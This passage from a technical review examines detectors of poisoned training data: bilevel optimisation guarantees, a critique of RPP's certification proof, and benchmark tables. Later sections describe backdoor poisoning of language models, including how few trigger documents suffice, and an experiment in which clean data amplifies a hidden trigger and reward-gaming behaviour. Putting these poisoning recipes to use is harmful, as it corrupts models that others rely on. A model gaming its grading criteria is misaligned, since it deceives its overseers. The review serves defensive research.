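Ordinary convexity of the inner objective is not enough. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) cites an earlier result that, under this condition, the outer objective can be discontinuous and have no stationary points (points where its gradient is zero). In the five-sample example, suppose the defender can blend masks A and B in any proportion, and the scores blend in the same proportion. The inner objective is now linear, and therefore convex, but its best solution is still all A or all B except at a tie, so the outer value still jumps from 0.29 to −1.01.

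A weaker condition than strong convexity, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz (PŁ), allows several inner solutions. It requires, for some positive constant μ,

$$2\mu\left(h(y) - h^*\right) \leq \lVert \nabla h(y) \rVert^2,$$

where h\* is the minimum of h. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under PŁ Conditions*, prove that their method finds a point where the outer gradient is at most ε after roughly 1/ε² gradient computations. Making the gradient ten times smaller thus takes about 100 times the work. The method needs no second derivatives and chooses its own step sizes.

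It avoids the inverse matrix by solving the inner problem twice, once for G and once for G + σF with a small σ. If y_σ is the second solution, the hypergradient is approximately

$$\nabla_x F(x, y_\sigma) + \frac{\nabla_x G(x, y_\sigma) - \nabla_x G(x, y^*)}{\sigma}.$$

For F = (x − 2)² + y² and G = (y − x)², this gives 2(x − 2) + 2x/(1 + σ), which approaches the exact answer as σ shrinks.

The guarantee requires G + σF to satisfy the PŁ condition for every small σ, and the outer objective to have a lower bound. Meta-Sift can violate both requirements. Its outer problem maximises the loss on low-weight samples, so in a minimisation F is minus that loss. A sample with weight v then contributes

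$$\left[v - \sigma(1 - v)\right] L$$

to G + σF. When v is close to zero, the bracket is negative, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The sum can therefore fall without end if the network gets that sample more and more wrong, so there is no minimum for the condition to refer to. ASSET's objective can also fall without limit as the loss on poisoned images rises. For both methods, stopping after a limited number of steps is part of the design, and a proof of convergence to a minimum would have nothing to converge to.

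MSPC has bounded scores, but its outer objective fails the more basic requirement of being differentiable. Standard guarantees apply to SCR's separate reconstruction step, which is convex, but not to the search for the shared shift.

For general non-convex inner problems, even the definition of the outer objective is open to question. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) points out that a solver generally cannot find the global inner solutions on which it depends. Many methods therefore accept any point where the inner gradient is zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, show the danger with F = (x − 2)² + y² and

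$$G = \tfrac{1}{4} y^4 - \tfrac{1}{2} x y^2.$$

The inner gradient is y(y² − x). For positive x, it is zero at y = 0, but this point is a peak of G, and the minima are at y = ±√x. At the minima, the outer objective is (x − 2)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5, with a value of 1.75. A solver that accepts the peak can stop at x = 2 and y = 0, where the outer value is lower, at 0, but the inner problem is not solved.

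PROBE, the algorithm by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, adds small random disturbances when the inner gradient is nearly zero, to move the search away from such points. It then adds a small amount of upward curvature, which makes the matrix invertible, and computes the hypergradient. The added curvature is reduced over time. They prove that, with high probability, a combined measure of the squared outer gradient and the inner error shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/5), where T is the number of outer steps. At this rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 316 times as many outer steps. The number of inner steps per outer step also grows, so the guarantee requires about three million times as many inner steps in total, apart from logarithmic factors.

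One of their experiments resembles Meta-Sift's problem. The outer level weighted several datasets of mixed quality, and the inner level trained a language model on the weighted mix. Without the random disturbances, the search found solutions that looked better at the inner level but were worse at the outer one. Unlike Meta-Sift's problem, the experiment used a separate validation set and weighted whole datasets instead of single samples.

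PROBE's guarantee assumes smooth objectives and exact gradients, but the detectors use small random batches, and MSPC also uses a step function. The guarantee covers only convergence to a local minimum of the inner problem. If a mask that has shrunk to nothing is such a minimum, small disturbances will not bring it back. Convergence also does not guarantee detection. In the five-sample example, the wrong split is a local minimum of the outer objective, so an algorithm that provably converges could stop there and leave both poisoned samples in the data.

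## Outside tests, certified detection and text data

The detectors' own designers ran most of the experiments described so far. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and then ran more than a dozen of the defences themselves.

Most of the papers rely on a narrow set of tests. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class dataset. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running times. None of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021.

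Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs, five attacks and poison ratios from 0 to 20%. They tested Meta-Sift and SCALE-UP but not MSPC, ASSET or SCR. The table gives percentages averaged over attacks and networks. With no attack or defence, accuracy averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison: accuracy | CIFAR-100, 5% poison: accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K, no poison: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison: accuracy / ASR |
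|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 61.2 / 78.0 | 20.2 | 19.0 / 87.1 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 0.1 | 15.5 / 97.7 |

I-BAU's low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K means little, because the repaired networks classify almost no images correctly. Meta-Sift is the only method that looks good there, but its results on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 are hard to reconcile. Training on a small subset would explain its low accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the attack success rate of 47.5% suggests that the subset contained poisoned images. On ImageNet-1K, its accuracy is as high as without a defence, which a network trained from scratch on a small subset could hardly achieve.

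Pretraining may explain the difference. The vision transformer in these tests reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is implausible without pretraining on other images. If the ImageNet-1K networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, they could have stayed accurate and free of the backdoor almost regardless of which images Meta-Sift selected.

The ImageNet-1K tests are also uninformative about clean-label attacks. Each class makes up only about 0.1% of the dataset, so altering every image in one class would still fall short of the lowest poison ratio of 0.5%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K without any defence.

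Abad and colleagues used every method's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they would after tuning, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune for it. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

The published tests of MSPC and SCR use at most 200 classes, and both methods would be harder to use with 1,000. SCR would need 30,000 clean labelled images. At a poison ratio of 5%, MSPC would still leave one poisoned image for every two clean ones in the target class, even with a TPR of 99%.

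### RPP and its guarantees

Lin and colleagues designed Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) to detect poisoned samples in datasets with uneven class sizes. Such datasets are easier to attack. On a version of MNIST with one class much larger than the rest, a poison ratio of 0.3% was enough for an attack success rate above 95%.

RPP adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, and then computes

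$$s(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_c \left| p_c(x) - p_c(x + \epsilon_j) \right|, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where p_c is the probability of class c and J is normally 3. If noise changes two class probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the change is 0.2. A low score is suspicious because a strong trigger keeps the prediction steady. Guo and colleagues found noise less useful than brightening, but their test only counted whether the predicted class survived, whereas RPP also registers smaller changes.

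The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which sets cut-offs by ranking. The defender scores n clean images and flags every training image that scores no higher than the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest of them. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, that is the sixth lowest. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, whatever that distribution's shape, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being flagged is 6/101, or 5.9%.

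The 5.9% false positive rate (FPR) is an average over possible calibration sets, and the true rate for a single set varies with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. On balanced CIFAR-10, the measured FPR was 5.9% for BadNets, 16% for Sleeper Agent and 20% for Narcissus, and the last two are far too high to be chance. The model has trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images, so its predictions may be steadier on the inspected ones. But that should affect BadNets too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Giving the calibration set the same class mix as the training data made little difference for most attacks.

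The second guarantee, which Lin and colleagues call certification, concerns the size of the trigger δ. Let p be the probability of the target class for the triggered image, p̄ an upper limit on the chance that the original image with noise goes to that class, and ζ an upper limit on the triggered image's score. They assume that noise lowers the target-class probability of triggered images, which held for at least 99.6% of them in tests on CIFAR-10. Their theorem states that RPP is certain to detect the image if

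$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \geq \sigma \left( \Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) \right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.4 and p̄ = 0.05, the trigger would need a size of at least 1.87.

But the published proof establishes the reverse. It first shows that the score of a triggered image is at least

$$p - \Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2 / \sigma \right),$$

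and concludes that if the score is at most ζ, the trigger must have the stated size. A low score therefore implies a large trigger, but a large trigger need not produce a low score. Suppose a trigger has size 3, but noise destroys its effect and cuts the target-class probability from 0.99 to 0.1. The score is then at least 0.89, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 misses the image.

The algorithm also uses the detection threshold as ζ. If the score is below that threshold, RPP flags the image whatever the size of the trigger, so the certificate adds nothing. Checking the condition would also require δ and p, which a defender doesn't know.

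RPP still did well in the experiments. These are average TPR / FPR values over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent, calculated from the individual results:

| Detector | Balanced classes | One class 100 times as large | One class 200 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 95 / 9 | 71 / 13 | 59 / 13 |
| IBD-PSC | 91 / 10 | 63 / 19 | 43 / 24 |
| MSPC | 86 / 19 | 31 / 10 | 17 / 8 |
| ASSET | 82 / 14 | 8 / 6 | 5 / 2 |

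RPP's lead over IBD-PSC is small on balanced data and grows as class sizes become more uneven. But at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 1 and a poison ratio of 0.3%, only about one in 60 images that RPP flags would be poisoned. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with naturally uneven class sizes, the TPR ranged from 75% to 87% and the FPR from 11% to 24% across six attacks.

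Lin and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the score and uses a fainter trigger on 10% of the images. RPP caught 99.7% of these images on balanced data and 47% at a ratio of 200 to 1. In another test, the attacker left the correct labels on a fifth of the triggered images and added noise to them. The TPR was 90% on balanced data and 60% at 200 to 1.

### Poison in language models

Text datasets can be far larger than image datasets, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with dataset size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the words and word fragments that a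 language model reads). The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

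Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model receives. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

These numbers make detection very hard. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contains about 260 million documents. An FPR of 0.2%, SCR's best average on images, would mean flagging about 520,000 clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones. A high TPR might matter less than a low FPR, because removing 150 of the 250 would leave only 100, too few in this experiment. But an attacker could plant more. The compute required is another obstacle, since most of the detectors above start by training a model on all the suspect data. They would be more practical for fine-tuning datasets.

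### What could replace a pixel mask

MSPC cannot run on text in its present form because it multiplies input values. Multiplying a pixel's value makes it brighter, but it still shows the same part of the picture. A token's number only identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary, so multiplying token 500 by three gives token 1,500, which is probably an unrelated word.

A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, which a defender could multiply. However, many language models rescale their internal vectors before each layer, which cancels much of the change. A defender might do better to scale the parameters of these rescaling steps, much as IBD-PSC does in image networks.

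A mask over positions in the text would fail for another reason. The fifth token is a different word in every document, and a trigger phrase can appear anywhere. A shared mask could instead have one value for each vocabulary entry, so that it keeps a trigger word wherever it occurs. With e_i as the embedding of the token at position i, m as the mask value for that token, and e₀ as a neutral embedding, the masked text would be

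$$e'_i = m_{t_i} e_i + (1 - m_{t_i})\, e_0,$$

where tᵢ is the vocabulary entry at position i. The values of m can vary continuously, so a defender could fit them by gradient descent as in MSPC. This would suit a rare trigger word but not a phrase made of common words, and it would miss triggers based on style or sentence structure.

Another possibility is to mask internal features instead of words. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, do this for images. For each class k, they use a few clean examples to fit a mask v by solving

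$$\min_v \sum_x \left[ L\left(h(a(x) \odot v), k\right) - L\left(h(a(x) \odot (1 - v)), k\right) \right].$$

Here a computes the features, h is the rest of the network and L is the classification loss. The mask keeps features that are enough to recognise the class and leaves out the rest. The method then searches for a trigger in directions unlike the class's natural features. It shows whether a trained model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the poisoned samples, though one could fit a similar mask to suspected texts. The experiments on poisoned text described here used neither kind of mask, so both are only suggestions.

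*SEAL* (2024) uses bi-level optimisation to train a selector that chooses text data for safer fine-tuning. A selector learnt with a small model can also choose data for a larger one, which reduces computation. The method targets safety in general, not backdoors. If the outer problem measures only how the model responds to ordinary prompts, it provides little signal for removing poisoned examples whose backdoor activates only with a trigger.

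BAIT and CLIBE, two of the defences that Abad and colleagues list, target backdoors in language models, but they inspect the trained model rather than the training samples. The methods covered here therefore include no bi-level detector of poisoned text.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A detector for text may also have to consider samples together, because the same poisoned examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German.

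They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

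The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, always under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were instead clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

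Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. The poisoned examples always contain both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so either could account for the German trait. Let t and g be the shares of the trait that the model attributes to the task and the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, their result follows from minimising

$$n_p (1 - t - g)^2 + (a + q\, n_c)\, t^2 + c\, g^2.$$

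The constants a and c penalise changes to the original model, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so they make a large t costly. Setting both derivatives to zero gives (a + q n_c) t = c g = n_p (1 − t − g), and therefore

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\, n_c)}.$$

Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give g = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises g to 0.76, while adding unrelated data instead (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers indeed reduced the German rate to zero.

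The formula is only a rough guide. For perfectly matched clean data, it predicts a peak near 50% poison, whereas the measured peak was 30%. It also cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones. The language experiments cover only two small models and mostly use a form of fine-tuning that trains a limited set of added parameters.

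Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference. This does not contradict the result, because they used poisoned documents that openly showed the unwanted behaviour and always mixed them with clean text.

A sample therefore has no fixed degree of harm that a detector could measure in isolation. In the regression model, adding one poisoned list to the 5,000 raises g by about c g²/n_p², and this increase is about 570 times as large with the 100,000 clean lists as without them. A filter that checks each list separately finds only numbers, and a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may conclude that it is safe.

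Methods that first train a model on the whole suspect dataset, such as MSPC, SCR and RPP, preserve the mixture in which the backdoor forms. HARVEY is more vulnerable because it changes that mixture by training on an increasingly pure set of suspects. An experiment with MNIST suggests that this change matters less for dirty-label images. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network classified as 7 from 10% to 61%. But with or without the clean images, the network classified nearly all patched test images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7, so a network trained mostly on poison could still recognise samples like those it had trained on.

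Removing the trigger may be easier than finding the poisoned samples. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that anyone mixing data from several sources first standardise the templates and tags that reveal where it came from, but they have not tested this. Standardising would not help against a trigger that is part of the content itself.
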